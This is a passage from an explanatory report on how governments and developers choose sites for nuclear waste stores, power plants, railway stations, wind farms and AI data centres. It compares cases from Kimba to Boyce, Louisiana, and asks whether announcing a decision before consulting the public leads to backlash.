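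The Barngarla people hold native title in the area, a legal recognition of their traditional rights to land. Most of them lived outside the district and could not vote. They held their own ballot, and all 83 people who voted opposed the site. As at Searsport, the result depended on who counted as the host community.

In February 2020 the resources minister announced that the facility would go to Napandee. The government then tried to name the site in an act of parliament, which would have made it harder to challenge in court, but could not get the bill through the Senate. So it went back to the ordinary procedure, in which the minister declares a site after inviting comments. A new minister, Keith Pitt, had spent months publicly promoting Napandee before he invited comments in August 2021. He declared the site in November.

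The Barngarla sued, and in July 2023 the Federal Court set aside the declaration. It was enough for the court that a fair-minded observer might have thought Pitt had made up his mind before considering the comments, whether or not he actually had.

The Labor government that took office in 2022 had defended the declaration in court, but it decided not to appeal and gave up the site. Australia still has no national facility, and its waste remains in storage at more than 100 places.

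A clear majority in the town of Kimba wanted the project, and no safety finding stopped it. Of the five cases, Kimba shows the most direct link between consulting too late and a project ending. It is also the least typical example of decide-announce-defend, since the government had a volunteer and a local vote before it chose the site. After those steps, the government seems to have treated the last round of comments as a formality.

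### A review of 39 siting efforts

Five cases cannot provide a failure rate. *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting; 40 Years of Experience* (Voss, Newman and Nagtzaam, 2016) comes closest to providing one. This conference paper reviews 39 attempts to site radioactive waste facilities in democratic countries over four decades, covering all types of waste and both storage and permanent disposal. Voss and colleagues count 13 successes, 18 failures and 8 efforts still under way.

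They wrote a short history of each attempt, drawing heavily on a book by two of them, and then put the attempt on one of the three lists. They do not say how they chose the cases or what an attempt had to achieve to count as a success. Of the 18 failures, nine have the label "political failure", three have a mixed technical and political label, one has a legal and political label, and five have no such label.

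The totals depend heavily on how sites are counted. Yucca Mountain is listed as under way, although its entry describes it as a political failure. Hanford and Deaf Smith County are listed as failures, but they were Yucca Mountain's rivals, and any search that compares sites will reject some. Nirex's sites are counted together as one failure, while three low-level waste sites in Texas are counted separately. The totals also leave out five more storage facilities, named in a footnote, that Germany sited successfully. Adding just those five would raise the number of successes to 18, equal to the number of failures.

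Some of the sites listed as successes are also odd. One is a low-level waste site in Utah whose approval involved payments that led to prosecutions. Another is Konrad, a German mine that the government selected in 1975 and that had not yet received any waste. A third is a store at Villar de Cañas, which Spain's government has since abandoned.

Voss and colleagues describe decide-announce-defend in their introduction but do not sort their cases by siting method. They mark two successes as consent-based, the Spanish store and a low-level waste site at Gyeongju in South Korea, and note that the Finnish community had a right to withdraw. Most of the other entries include too little detail about who knew what, and when, to classify them. Readers therefore cannot calculate from this review how often decide-announce-defend fails, or whether it fails more often than the alternatives.

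The individual histories are more useful than the totals. Several failures began with a willing host. In Utah, a Native American tribe agreed to store spent fuel and the project received its federal license, but Interior Department decisions about land and rail access helped to stop it. In South Korea in 1993, some residents of the Gyeongsang provinces asked for a facility and others rejected it. Choosing the site first evidently does not always lead to failure, at least if the community can still refuse. The American government chose the site of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a working repository in New Mexico for long-lived military waste, without asking for volunteers. The project had strong local support, which the community could withdraw at any time.

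### What can the record prove?

Researchers often choose cases because something went wrong. Greeves and colleagues studied failures so that planners could learn from them, and found poor communication, unclear plans and site selection that outsiders could not follow. But a study of failures alone cannot show that these faults caused the failures, because successful projects may have had the same faults.

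Failed sites also attract more attention than successful ones, which makes the method seem to fail more often than it does. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose that developers choose 100 sites in private, and 70 are built while 30 fail. If writers cover every failure but only one success in ten, a reader will find 30 failures and 7 successes. The method will seem to fail 81 percent of the time instead of 30 percent.

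Lanyu, a small island off Taiwan that is home to the indigenous Tao people, is an example of an imposed site that was built. Officials chose it in 1974 to store low-level waste, and the first shipment arrived in 1982. By 1996 the store had received 97,672 drums. Some residents say officials told them the building would be a fish cannery or a pineapple factory, and that elders who could not read Chinese signed their consent. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council denied this, saying its plans always described a waste store and a large notice at the site also identified it as one.

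Lanyu would probably count as a success by the standard of Voss and colleagues, since the store opened and operated for years. Taiwan was under martial law at the time, and the Tao had little chance to organize against the plan. They have protested since the late 1980s, and in 2019 the government approved compensation of NT$2.55 billion, but the drums are still there. A review limited to democracies leaves out the places where decide-announce-defend was most likely to get something built. The method may fail mainly where opponents can use courts, elections and a free press against it.

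Each of the projects that did fail had other problems as well.

| Site | Chosen | Stopped | Technical doubts | Politics when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 1987 | 2010 | Disputed; regulator's staff later found it met the standards | New president had promised to stop it |
| Elstow and three others | 1983–86 | 1987 | Not the stated reason | Election six weeks away |
| Sellafield | 1991 | 1997 | Serious doubts at the inquiry | Election six weeks away |
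| Gorleben | 1977 | 2020 | Official reason for exclusion | Parties had agreed on a new search |
| Scanzano Jonico | 2003 | 2003 | No time to test them | Mass protest in the region |
| Kimba | 2020–21 | 2023 | Not the reason | New government since 2022 |

The politics was partly a result of how the sites were chosen, though. Reid said that his defeat in 1987 stayed with him, and he used his later power to undo it. British ministers had reason to worry about four constituencies before an election because Nirex had announced sites in them. An imposed choice gives its opponents a grievance, and a repository takes so long to build that they will probably get several chances to act on it. Six presidential elections took place between the 1987 deal on Yucca Mountain and the halt in 2010.

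The effect of distrust of nuclear power is harder to separate from the effect of the siting method. All three American finalists faced strong local opposition by 1986, when the government was still comparing sites as the law required. More recently, two companies got federal licenses to store spent fuel in Texas and New Mexico, but the states objected. In 2025 the Supreme Court threw out a ruling against the Texas license, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither developer is reported to be going ahead against the state's wishes. Some people will oppose nuclear waste however a government chooses the site. Comparing these cases with projects that don't involve radiation is one way to find out how much of the reaction is about the waste.

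There is better evidence that an imposed choice damages later attempts. In 2026 the Department of Energy invited every state to propose a nuclear campus that could include waste disposal. Nevada did not respond, and its nuclear projects director said the main reason was the government's earlier efforts at Yucca Mountain, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nevada has no interest in hosting DOE state lifecycle hub* (2026). Payne, who helped run public workshops on waste siting in the United States, found that the Yucca Mountain episode had led people elsewhere to expect politics to decide where waste goes. He has an interest in this conclusion because he designs public engagement for a living, but he also reports that 11 states now have laws restricting nuclear waste.

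The damage is not universal. More than two dozen states responded to the invitation. Even in Nevada, a Republican candidate for Congress described himself as "pro-Yucca Mountain" in September 2026 (Racker, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Why a Nevada congressional candidate is pro-Yucca Mountain*).

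## Did power plants, railways and wind farms meet the same reaction?

Railway stations, wind farms and power reactors have all provoked serious opposition when developers or governments chose a site before consulting the public. This happened even though stations and wind farms involve no radiation, and a reactor usually brings a town more jobs and taxes than a waste store does. But opponents stopped fewer of these projects than waste sites, and the cost of the backlash is often easier to measure.

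### Seabrook, New Hampshire

In May 1968 the Public Service Company of New Hampshire announced a nuclear plant at Newington, according to The Day's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate*. *Seabrook* (Bupp, 1985), a history of the project's finances, explains that federal regulators rejected the site because they thought a nearby air base made the risk of a bomber crashing into the plant too high. The company moved the project to Seabrook, a small coastal town, shelved it in 1969 and revived it in 1972 with two reactors. A town meeting approved the plan unanimously.

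The first major American environmental laws came in while this was happening. According to O'Hare and colleagues, the company had planned the plant and arranged its financing entirely on engineering and economic grounds, and it did not reconsider in response to the laws. Its officials thought of the reactors as clean and "smokeless" and found it hard to believe that reasonable people might object. If The Day's dates are right, the company had about three years to reconsider before it revived the plan.

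The longest fight was over cooling water. The plant would take in more than a billion gallons of seawater a day and return it about 40 degrees warmer, which opponents said would harm shellfish and other marine life. In June 1975 the regional head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the cooling system. He reversed his decision in November 1976, after the company refused to supply further information. The EPA's national head overruled him in June 1977. A federal court threw out that ruling in February 1978 because it relied on evidence opponents had no chance to challenge. In August 1978 the national head approved the system again. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended and restored the building permit, and work on the site started for the third time in little more than two years.

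These hearings could halt construction, unlike the ones in Nevada. But they were mostly about the cooling system, and many opponents did not want the plant at all. O'Hare and colleagues report that the company's design changes did not address these opponents' basic fears or reduce the opposition.

The town itself became less enthusiastic once construction began. Traffic and noise increased, and residents lost access to the harbor. During a serious water shortage, the company refused to use less water and went to court to stop the town from imposing limits. Residents voted against the plant in non-binding referendums in 1976 and 1977. Most seem to have put up with it anyway because it had halved the town's tax rate.

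Others turned to civil disobedience. The first person arrested at the Seabrook site spent 36 hours on top of a weather tower in January 1976, according to the Sun Journal. On April 30, 1977, more than 2,000 people occupied the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. HISTORY.com's *Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site* reports that the authorities held some of them in National Guard armories for up to two weeks.

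The cost of the plant then became a political issue. In May 1977 state regulators let the company raise its rates by 20 percent, half of it to help pay for Seabrook. The legislature passed a bill to stop utilities charging customers for unfinished plants, but the governor vetoed it. His opponent in the 1978 election made the charges a major issue, won, and signed a similar bill. Without that income the company tried to sell part of its share, but the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 deterred most buyers.

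The company filed for bankruptcy in 1988, the first major investor-owned utility to do so since the Depression, according to Time. Two electric cooperatives with small stakes also went bankrupt, *A Nightmare Named Seabrook* notes. The owners originally planned two reactors for $973 million but finished only one, which cost $6.5 billion and won its commercial license in March 1990. It still runs, and Citizens Count's *Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant* reports that its license now lasts until 2050.

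If the company had chosen and defended the plant more openly, it might have avoided much of the legal fight and still gone bankrupt. Bupp calls the three-year cooling dispute extremely costly. The plant's estimated price rose from about $900 million to $2 billion during the dispute, though inflation would have raised it anyway. Opposition also held up the finished reactor for several years after the autumn of 1986. But Bupp blames mismanagement by both the company and its regulators, and thinks the company's most expensive mistakes came after 1980, when it kept building despite clear warnings that it couldn't afford to.

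The order of events at Seabrook was common, although the case itself was extreme. *Public Participation in Energy Facility Siting I* (1990) examined six coal and nuclear plants in the Ohio River Basin. The public had no part in the early screening of sites, and utilities damaged trust by buying land before the draft environmental study came out. The process also hurt the utilities, which faced changing rules and the threat of lawsuits after they had committed themselves.

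### Stuttgart 21

Stuttgart's main railway station is a terminus, so trains leave the way they came in. Stuttgart 21 is a project to replace it with an underground station that trains can run straight through, and to free about 100 hectares of central land for building. The head of the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, presented the idea with federal, state and city leaders at a press conference in April 1994. They signed a framework agreement the next year. Residents could inspect the detailed plans and object to them under Germany's ordinary planning procedure. The federal railway authority approved the new station in 2005.

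In 2007 opponents collected about 67,000 signatures for a local referendum. The city council refused to hold one, largely because the city had already committed to the project, and a court upheld the refusal in 2009. The partners signed the main financing contract that April, and work began in February 2010.

The largest protests came only when people could see the demolition. Tens of thousands demonstrated that summer. On September 30, police used water cannon and pepper spray to clear a park so that workers could cut down trees. They injured more than 100 people and left one man almost blind. A court later ruled the operation unlawful.

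The state government then agreed to mediation under Heiner Geißler, a retired politician from the governing Christian Democrats. For several weeks in October and November 2010, engineers and campaigners argued about timetables, tunnels and costs on live television. These debates were probably a better public examination of the project than anything in the previous 16 years. But the contracts remained in force, and there was no obvious compromise between a station above ground and one below it. Geißler recommended building the underground station with some improvements and a computer test of its capacity. He also argued that future projects should involve the public much earlier.

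In March 2011 the Christian Democrats lost control of the state after almost 58 years. The Fukushima nuclear accident two weeks earlier had helped the Greens, so the station was only part of the reason. The new Green premier opposed Stuttgart 21, but his Social Democrat partners supported it, and the two parties agreed to hold a referendum on it.

That November, 58.9 percent of voters rejected a law to withdraw the state's share of the funding, as did 52.9 percent even in the city of Stuttgart. The result gave the project the democratic approval it had lacked, and the protests shrank. But the project's supporters said cancelling it would cost up to €1.5 billion, so a vote to withdraw could mean paying a large bill for nothing. A referendum in 1996 might have produced the same result, but voters could have compared the two stations without facing such a bill.

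The official cost has risen from about €4.5 billion in 2009 to more than €11 billion. The station was supposed to open in 2019, and in November 2025 Deutsche Bahn gave up its plan to open part of it in December 2026. Difficult tunnelling, fire safety and digital signalling caused much of the delay, so the protests can't be blamed for all of it.

In 2013 Germany added a rule on early public participation to its administrative procedure law. Authorities must now encourage the developers of large projects to tell affected people about their plans and hear their views, if possible before applying for permission. Developers don't have to do this, and those that do can wait until they have chosen the site, since that usually happens well before the application.

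### French reactors

France's independent National Commission for Public Debate organizes several months of meetings on a large project, and the discussion is supposed to include whether to build it at all. The commission then reports what people said without taking a side. The developer has to respond publicly but keeps the power to decide.

The debate on a new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, ran from October 2005 to February 2006. EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, had chosen the site a year earlier. In July 2005 Parliament had passed an energy law that called for a new type of reactor to be operating by about 2015. So the public was discussing whether to build a reactor after the national government had more or less said it wanted one.

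In its written contribution to the debate, an anti-nuclear network discussed a classified document on whether the reactor could withstand an airliner crash. The commission removed the passage, and several groups withdrew in protest. EDF confirmed the project in May 2006. Thousands marched against it in nearby Cherbourg, but local resistance was much weaker than at Seabrook because Flamanville already had two reactors and many jobs depended on them.

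EDF expected to finish the reactor in 2012 for €3.3 billion. It connected it to the grid in December 2024, at an estimated construction cost of about €13 billion. Faulty welds and other manufacturing problems caused most of the delay and extra cost, and opponents of the project contributed little.

The second debate, from October 2022 to February 2023, was about six more reactors, starting with a pair at Penly, also in Normandy. President Emmanuel Macron had announced the program in February 2022. In November, a few days after the debate opened, the government introduced a bill to speed up the construction of reactors at existing nuclear sites. The Senate added a clause dropping the national target of reducing nuclear power to half of electricity production, and passed the bill in January, while the debate was still going on.

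The government defended its bill by saying that it dealt with procedures and did not authorize any reactor. That fairly described the original bill but not the Senate's addition, which concerned the share of nuclear power, one of the things the public was supposed to be discussing. The commission objected publicly. The bill became law in June 2023, after the commission had reported on the debate, and EDF applied for permission to build at Penly the same month.

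France thus had an independent organizer and a formal right to question the whole project, both of which siting researchers often call for. The commission could run a fair discussion, but it could not make the president or Parliament wait for it to finish.

### Ontario's wind farms

In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario passed the Green Energy Act, which took away municipalities' power to refuse wind and solar projects. The premier, Dalton McGuinty, later explained this preemption to Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*. He said local control would have "driven a stake through the heart" of the program, because he expected each mayor to support wind power in principle but send the developer somewhere else, until word got out that Ontario was not serious.

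The policy succeeded in getting turbines built. By 2011 Ontario had signed contracts for about 5,500 megawatts of wind power, about the same capacity as five large reactors. Only one project failed between 2006 and 2012, because it lacked financing. In a 2010 poll, 90 percent of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. But more than 50 local groups organized against the turbines, and 78 municipalities passed non-binding resolutions opposing them.

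The Liberals fell one seat short of keeping their majority in the October 2011 election, and newspapers blamed the wind farms. Stokes, whose thesis became a journal article in 2016, tried to measure how many votes the party had lost because of the turbines. She studied the 26 of 107 electoral districts where developers had proposed wind projects. These contained 6,186 precincts, averaging about 350 voters each. By 2011, 184 precincts had a proposed or operating turbine, and 52 of those had an operating one.

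In her main analysis, she follows each precinct through the elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011, adjusts for its usual Liberal support and the general swing in each election, and measures any further change where turbines appeared. As a hypothetical example, if Liberal support fell by 10 points in precincts without turbines and by 14 points in precincts with them, the effect would be 4 points.

The provincial Liberals lost an extra 4 to 5 percentage points in precincts with a proposed turbine and 8 to 10 points in those with a working one. Stokes detected the loss up to 3 kilometers from a turbine but not at 4 or 5. Voters seem to have known whom to blame, since the federal Liberal Party, which had nothing to do with the policy, lost only 1 or 2 points in the same areas.

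Developers might have chosen places that were turning against the Liberals for other reasons. To account for this, Stokes made a second estimate that used wind strength to predict where turbines would go, reasoning that wind has little to do with politics. This gave a loss of about 8 points within 3 kilometers of a proposed turbine, somewhat larger than the first estimate.

Stokes estimates that the turbines lost the Liberals about 6,050 votes in total, which may not have changed the result in any district, so the newspapers were probably wrong to blame the turbines for the lost majority. The government still froze the wind policy in 2012, and Stokes thinks the local backlash was probably why. She sees this as a failure of accountability, because a small group of angry voters outweighed a large majority who liked wind power but did not base their votes on it.

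Stokes's results can't show how much of the anger was about losing local control. She compares places with turbines to places without them, and after 2009 the same law applied to all of them. Perhaps people near a turbine would have punished the government just as much if their own council had approved it. Some of the projects were also older than the law.

### Imposed and community-owned turbines

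Walker and Baxter (2017), in *Procedural justice in Canadian wind energy development*, compared Ontario with Nova Scotia, where the main wind program required local bodies such as municipalities, cooperatives and universities to own at least 51 percent of each project. They interviewed 54 people and sent a questionnaire to every home within 2 kilometers of a turbine in ten communities. They got 240 replies (127 from Ontario and 113 from Nova Scotia), a response rate of about 18 percent.

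| Share of residents who agreed that | Ontario | Nova Scotia |
|---|---|---|
| They approved of how the project was planned and built | 22.1% | 65.4% |
| They had ample opportunity to voice concerns before approval | 45.6% | 43.2% |
| Residents' concerns were adequately dealt with before approval | 17.8% | 34.4% |
| Participation led to meaningful changes | 14.1% | 10.4% |
| They felt in control of whether the turbines were built | 6.7% | 10.3% |

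Nova Scotians were three times as likely as Ontarians to approve of the process, but no more likely to say they had been able to speak. The developers behaved differently in the two provinces. In Ontario, 30.5 percent said the developer had used bullying tactics, compared with 8.2 percent in Nova Scotia. Only 15 percent of Ontarians said developers had moved some turbines further from homes when people raised concerns, compared with 35.7 percent of Nova Scotians. One Nova Scotian told the researchers that workers had put up a better clothesline pole for an elderly couple.

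Walker and Baxter also tested whether four parts of the process predicted local approval: information, the opportunity to take part, dealings with the developer, and the ability to affect the outcome. After they controlled for people's views on wind energy, their distance from the turbines and other factors, only the ability to affect the outcome was a statistically significant predictor.

It is still hard to attribute the whole difference to community ownership. *Toolkit for Turbines*, a report on wind development in the two provinces, notes that most of the Nova Scotia projects had only one to five turbines. Smaller projects might have been more popular under any rules. People who like the turbines may also remember the process more kindly, and a survey taken afterward can't show whether the process shaped their view of the turbines or the reverse. Experiments that vary when and how people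 are heard are better suited to that question.

The Nova Scotia program was also less local than it sounds. Only about a fifth of the residents who had a chance to invest knew about it. Some of the province's municipalities cover thousands of square kilometers, so the "community" that owned a project could be mostly people who never saw it. One resident who opposed her local project said the developers had let people come to meetings and speak, but that it "didn't change anything".

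### After the leases are signed

Even without a law like Ontario's, residents can find that the decision has already been made, because wind developers get land by signing private leases with farmers. Elmallah and Rand (2022), in *After the leases are signed, it's a done deal*, traced this process at Blue Creek in Ohio and Bent Tree in Minnesota, two wind farms that state agencies approved. They read the permit files and interviewed ten people, mainly state and local officials, as well as one representative of a developer. They did not interview residents, but they had survey answers from 64 people living near Blue Creek and 18 near Bent Tree.

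At both sites, the developer began negotiating with landowners before it applied for a permit. The official state guides describe planning as beginning with the application, so they don't include these meetings as participation. Yet the meetings were the earliest and most useful contact anyone had with the developer, and they were open only to people it intended to pay. A local official near Blue Creek described the project as a "done deal", the phrase used in the title, once the leases were in place.

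The first public meeting came before the application at Blue Creek and after it at Bent Tree. In the survey, 73 percent of Blue Creek respondents said they had heard about the project by the time it was announced, compared with 25 percent at Bent Tree. Most people at both sites felt they had had no say. State officials and the developer disagreed, saying the public could have had considerable influence through the hearings and comment periods.

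Local governments were not in a much stronger position. They had to negotiate with the developer over roads and community payments, though neither area had dealt with a wind farm before. Local officials told Elmallah and Rand that they got their information from the developer.

These few interviews and survey answers describe two projects and cannot show how American wind farms usually proceed. They fit the industry survey, in which most wind developers said they secure land before announcing a project. They also help explain the remark that opens *Deals in the Heartland* (Ochoa, Cook and Weil, 2023), an article on wind power in rural Indiana: "I'm not anti-wind. I'm anti-how-it-was-done-here."

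### Why did so many go ahead?

Opponents could object to these projects in many ways but had little power to block them. At Seabrook they could get permits suspended, but each agency ruled only on its own part of the project, and the company just had to outlast the appeals. Ontario's municipalities could pass only symbolic resolutions. Voters in Stuttgart's state had no real choice until the project there was well under way.

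Speed also helped. Ontario signed most of its contracts within a few years, before opponents could change the government, whereas a waste repository takes decades.

Who would pay for delay also mattered. Deutsche Bahn and EDF belong wholly or mostly to the state, and could survive overruns that would ruin a private company. Such overruns bankrupted New Hampshire's utility, but the reactor was not abandoned, because by 1988 it was ready to run and worth operating for whoever ended up owning it.

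The backlash did more to unseat politicians than to remove projects. New Hampshire's governor lost office and the Christian Democrats lost power in their state, though both defeats also had other causes, and construction continued under the winner in each case. Ontario's Liberals stayed in power until 2018, when they lost heavily, mainly over other issues. The new government cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts, at a cost of about C$231 million, repealed the Green Energy Act and gave municipalities back their powers over new projects. Nearly all the turbines already running stayed in place.

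The reaction to wind power has varied by place. In the United States, Democratic candidates seem to have gained votes where developers built turbines, while incumbents on average neither gained nor lost. Incumbents' losses in Ontario may therefore have had something to do with how the province handled siting, or simply with who lived near the turbines and what they received in return.

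## Are AI data centres being sited this way?

The public learns about many AI data centers in the United States much as it learned about power plants in the 1970s, except that local officials often know about the project early and have promised in writing not to tell residents. A data center is a warehouse-like building full of computers, and AI companies want very large ones. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies are expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026.

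A developer typically contacts a town's economic development office while still comparing sites. It asks officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal the project, and planning documents then use a code name. Meta's data center in Rosemount, Minnesota, was called "Project Bigfoot". According to Route Fifty (2025), a state senator recalled that a company employee attended public meetings and wrote to officials as "Ken Confidential".

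Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) seem to be normal practice. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found them in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia projects they surveyed. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide who is behind a project. Neither set of projects was a random sample, so these figures don't give a national rate. Projects can also be kept quiet without NDAs. PBS Wisconsin's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* describes seven major projects, four with NDAs, and finds secrecy in the other three too.

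Signing an NDA doesn't settle the choice of site, since the developer can still leave and the town can still refuse. But officials may negotiate tax breaks before residents know there is anything to discuss. Residents' influence then depends largely on which votes are left.

### Boyce, Louisiana

In Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people, the important vote came before the project was announced. A Gulf States Newsroom report published by Michigan Public traces the project through documents obtained with records requests. The developer, Applied Digital, signed the first NDAs with members of the state's economic development agency in December 2024. Residents began hearing rumors toward the end of 2025. When they asked, they got no answer or were told the details were confidential.

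In January 2026 the company signed NDAs with the state-created board that would negotiate the local deal. Every board member signed, as did at least five state senators and the parish assessor. The agreements called the project "Project Lightning" or "Project Pixel". On April 23 the board approved the deal in a public meeting, with little discussion. In May the state announced the project, a $3.6 billion campus on 300 acres that would draw 300 megawatts in its first phase, enough to power roughly 200,000 homes.

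The town hall took place in June, after the deal was done. Officials and the company told residents that an outside study had found the environmental impact would be negligible, then acknowledged that they would not release the study, and the crowd booed. Land clearing had begun by August.

This is decide-announce-defend in almost its original form. The board voted in public, but a resident who attended in April would have understood the vote only if they already knew what "the deal" was. The refusal to release the study is harder to explain than the earlier secrecy, because by June the company had its site and no longer needed to hide its plans from rival bidders.

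### Tucson, Arizona

In Tucson, residents found out while the project still needed a vote. On March 1, 2023, Pima County signed an NDA with Amazon's cloud computing division about "Project Blue". According to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026), the NDA barred the county from revealing even that the two were talking, unless Amazon agreed in writing or public-records law required disclosure. In June 2025, the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone 290 acres for the project. A local news site reported Amazon's involvement the following month.

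The land was outside the city limits, and the developer wanted Tucson to annex it so that the data center could use city water. The city council therefore had a decision to make after the project had become public. Residents packed the information meetings, and in August 2025 the council unanimously refused the annexation. The developer still pursued a revised version outside the city, with a cooling system that needs far less water.

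Pima County has since changed its rules so that all its NDAs expire 90 days before a vote by a county public body and the details become public, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*.

Tucson's council could still vote to refuse something the developer wanted, whereas the officials at the Boyce town hall were explaining a deal they had already approved. This probably explains much of the difference between Tucson and Boyce, though a desert city also has unusually strong reasons to worry about water.

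### Why do developers want confidentiality?

Developers have some of the usual reasons for hiding plans until the land is secure, and others more specific to the industry. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, told Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, that developers want to keep possible tenants' identities, the financing and the engineering plans confidential, and that the plans may contain trade secrets. They also don't want competing towns to know which properties they are considering. She admitted that construction workers tend to spread the news around town anyway.

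Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gave securities law as his main reason for using non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). The company's shares trade publicly, so an official who knows about an unannounced campus could break insider-trading rules without realizing it. Cummins said he would love to stop using NDAs because they feel "sneaky to people". Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argued that NDAs make companies more forthcoming with officials and bring more people into the discussions.

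These are reasonable grounds for some secrecy, but not for keeping everything secret until after the vote. Publishing the plan would solve the insider-trading problem, since the information would no longer be private. Protecting a trade secret in a server design doesn't require hiding a tax break. Secrecy also gives the developer a bargaining advantage that is less often mentioned, because it can go from parish to parish looking for the best deal while each parish knows only its own offer. According to a Type Investigations (2026) article, Louisiana state representative Danny McCormick said the purpose was simply to keep "the little people" from knowing until the deal was done.

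### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Three organizations publish counts, and they measure different things. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025, the group's own *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) covers the second quarter.

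Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Heatmap Pro, a market research service, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media for projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition.

| Counted by | Period | Projects | Value | What it counts |
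|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Not given | About $130 billion | Cancelled |

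Heatmap Pro's third-quarter dollar total is about twice Relae's, though both exclude projects that are only delayed. A few very large campuses that appear on only one list may explain some of the gap. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. But developers approach several towns before choosing one, so some cancelled projects have probably moved elsewhere, as Tucson's did. The dollar totals are best read as the value of proposals that failed in a particular place, which is more than the construction the country has lost.

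Opposition stopped more projects in 2026 than in 2025, but it is hard to say how likely any one project is to fail. Heatmap found that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local backlash this year, a figure that excludes projects that met no backlash.

Of the 16 cancelled projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments therefore used powers they already had to stop 11 of the 16. Ontario's municipalities had already lost those powers when they passed their resolutions against wind farms.

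### What have governments done about it?

Many local governments have adopted moratoria, temporary bans that give them time to write rules. Some acted before anyone had proposed a data center there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several moratoria from summer 2026. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, stopped new construction for 18 months. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached its neighbors. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reports that voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans in the November midterms.

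A developer cannot avoid a ban like Harpersville's by keeping quiet. Secrecy may even encourage one, because a town that suspects secret talks nearby has a reason to act before it hears of a project.

States have moved in the same direction. New York has a year-long moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, and the governor of Texas ordered a pause in connecting data centers to the grid. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April. By the end of July, states had enacted 47 data center bills or resolutions from their 2026 sessions, including 16 that imposed new regulations and nine that cut existing incentives, according to *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026).

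Limits on NDAs have made less progress. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bans, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). That month, Pennsylvania's governor banned the agreements for agencies he oversees. But Florida's legislature dropped a proposed ban, and the law it passed lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026).

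Companies have changed faster than the law. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in the week of the midterms, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Perhaps they decided that secrecy now provokes more opposition than it prevents. Saxena points out that the pledges don't always cover a company's partners or contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Amazon has not said whether it has released governments from existing agreements.

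Local opponents also face federal pressure. Uko (2026) reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that President Trump said communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". His administration has urged Congress to set national AI rules and streamline data center permitting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration*. Depending on what Congress writes, this could weaken local control, but it is not yet preemption of the kind Ontario used. Several state bills would instead give local governments more power to regulate data centers through zoning.

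A local refusal can fail even without a new law. Saline Township, Michigan, turned down a data center that Fortune values at $16 billion. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead.

### Objections that openness would not remove

Residents also object to the water and electricity that data centers use, the noise they make and the fuel their backup generators burn. In West Feliciana Parish, not far from Boyce, parish president Kenny Havard chose not to sign NDAs for a $10 billion data center. The parish posted the water and power agreements, the land purchases, the appraisals and the signed contract on its website. Residents still worry about water, power, noise and the tax incentives, but they can look up what the incentives are.

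The project is under construction, so a large data center can evidently get built in Louisiana without NDAs, although Bourgeois says her agency's work "just doesn't happen" without them. One parish isn't enough evidence to tell whether openness reduced the opposition or whether the next company would accept the same terms.

In Boyce the two kinds of complaint are harder to separate. Shannon McManus, who livestreamed the town hall, hoped the data center would bring jobs and accepted that such places have to exist, but he objected to learning about it after the decision. Foster Hensel, a beekeeper a few miles from the site, worried about his utility bills and the local environment, and was suspicious because he could not get more information. The environmental study was kept secret, so he had to take the company's word. Publishing it might have reassured him or given him better grounds to object.

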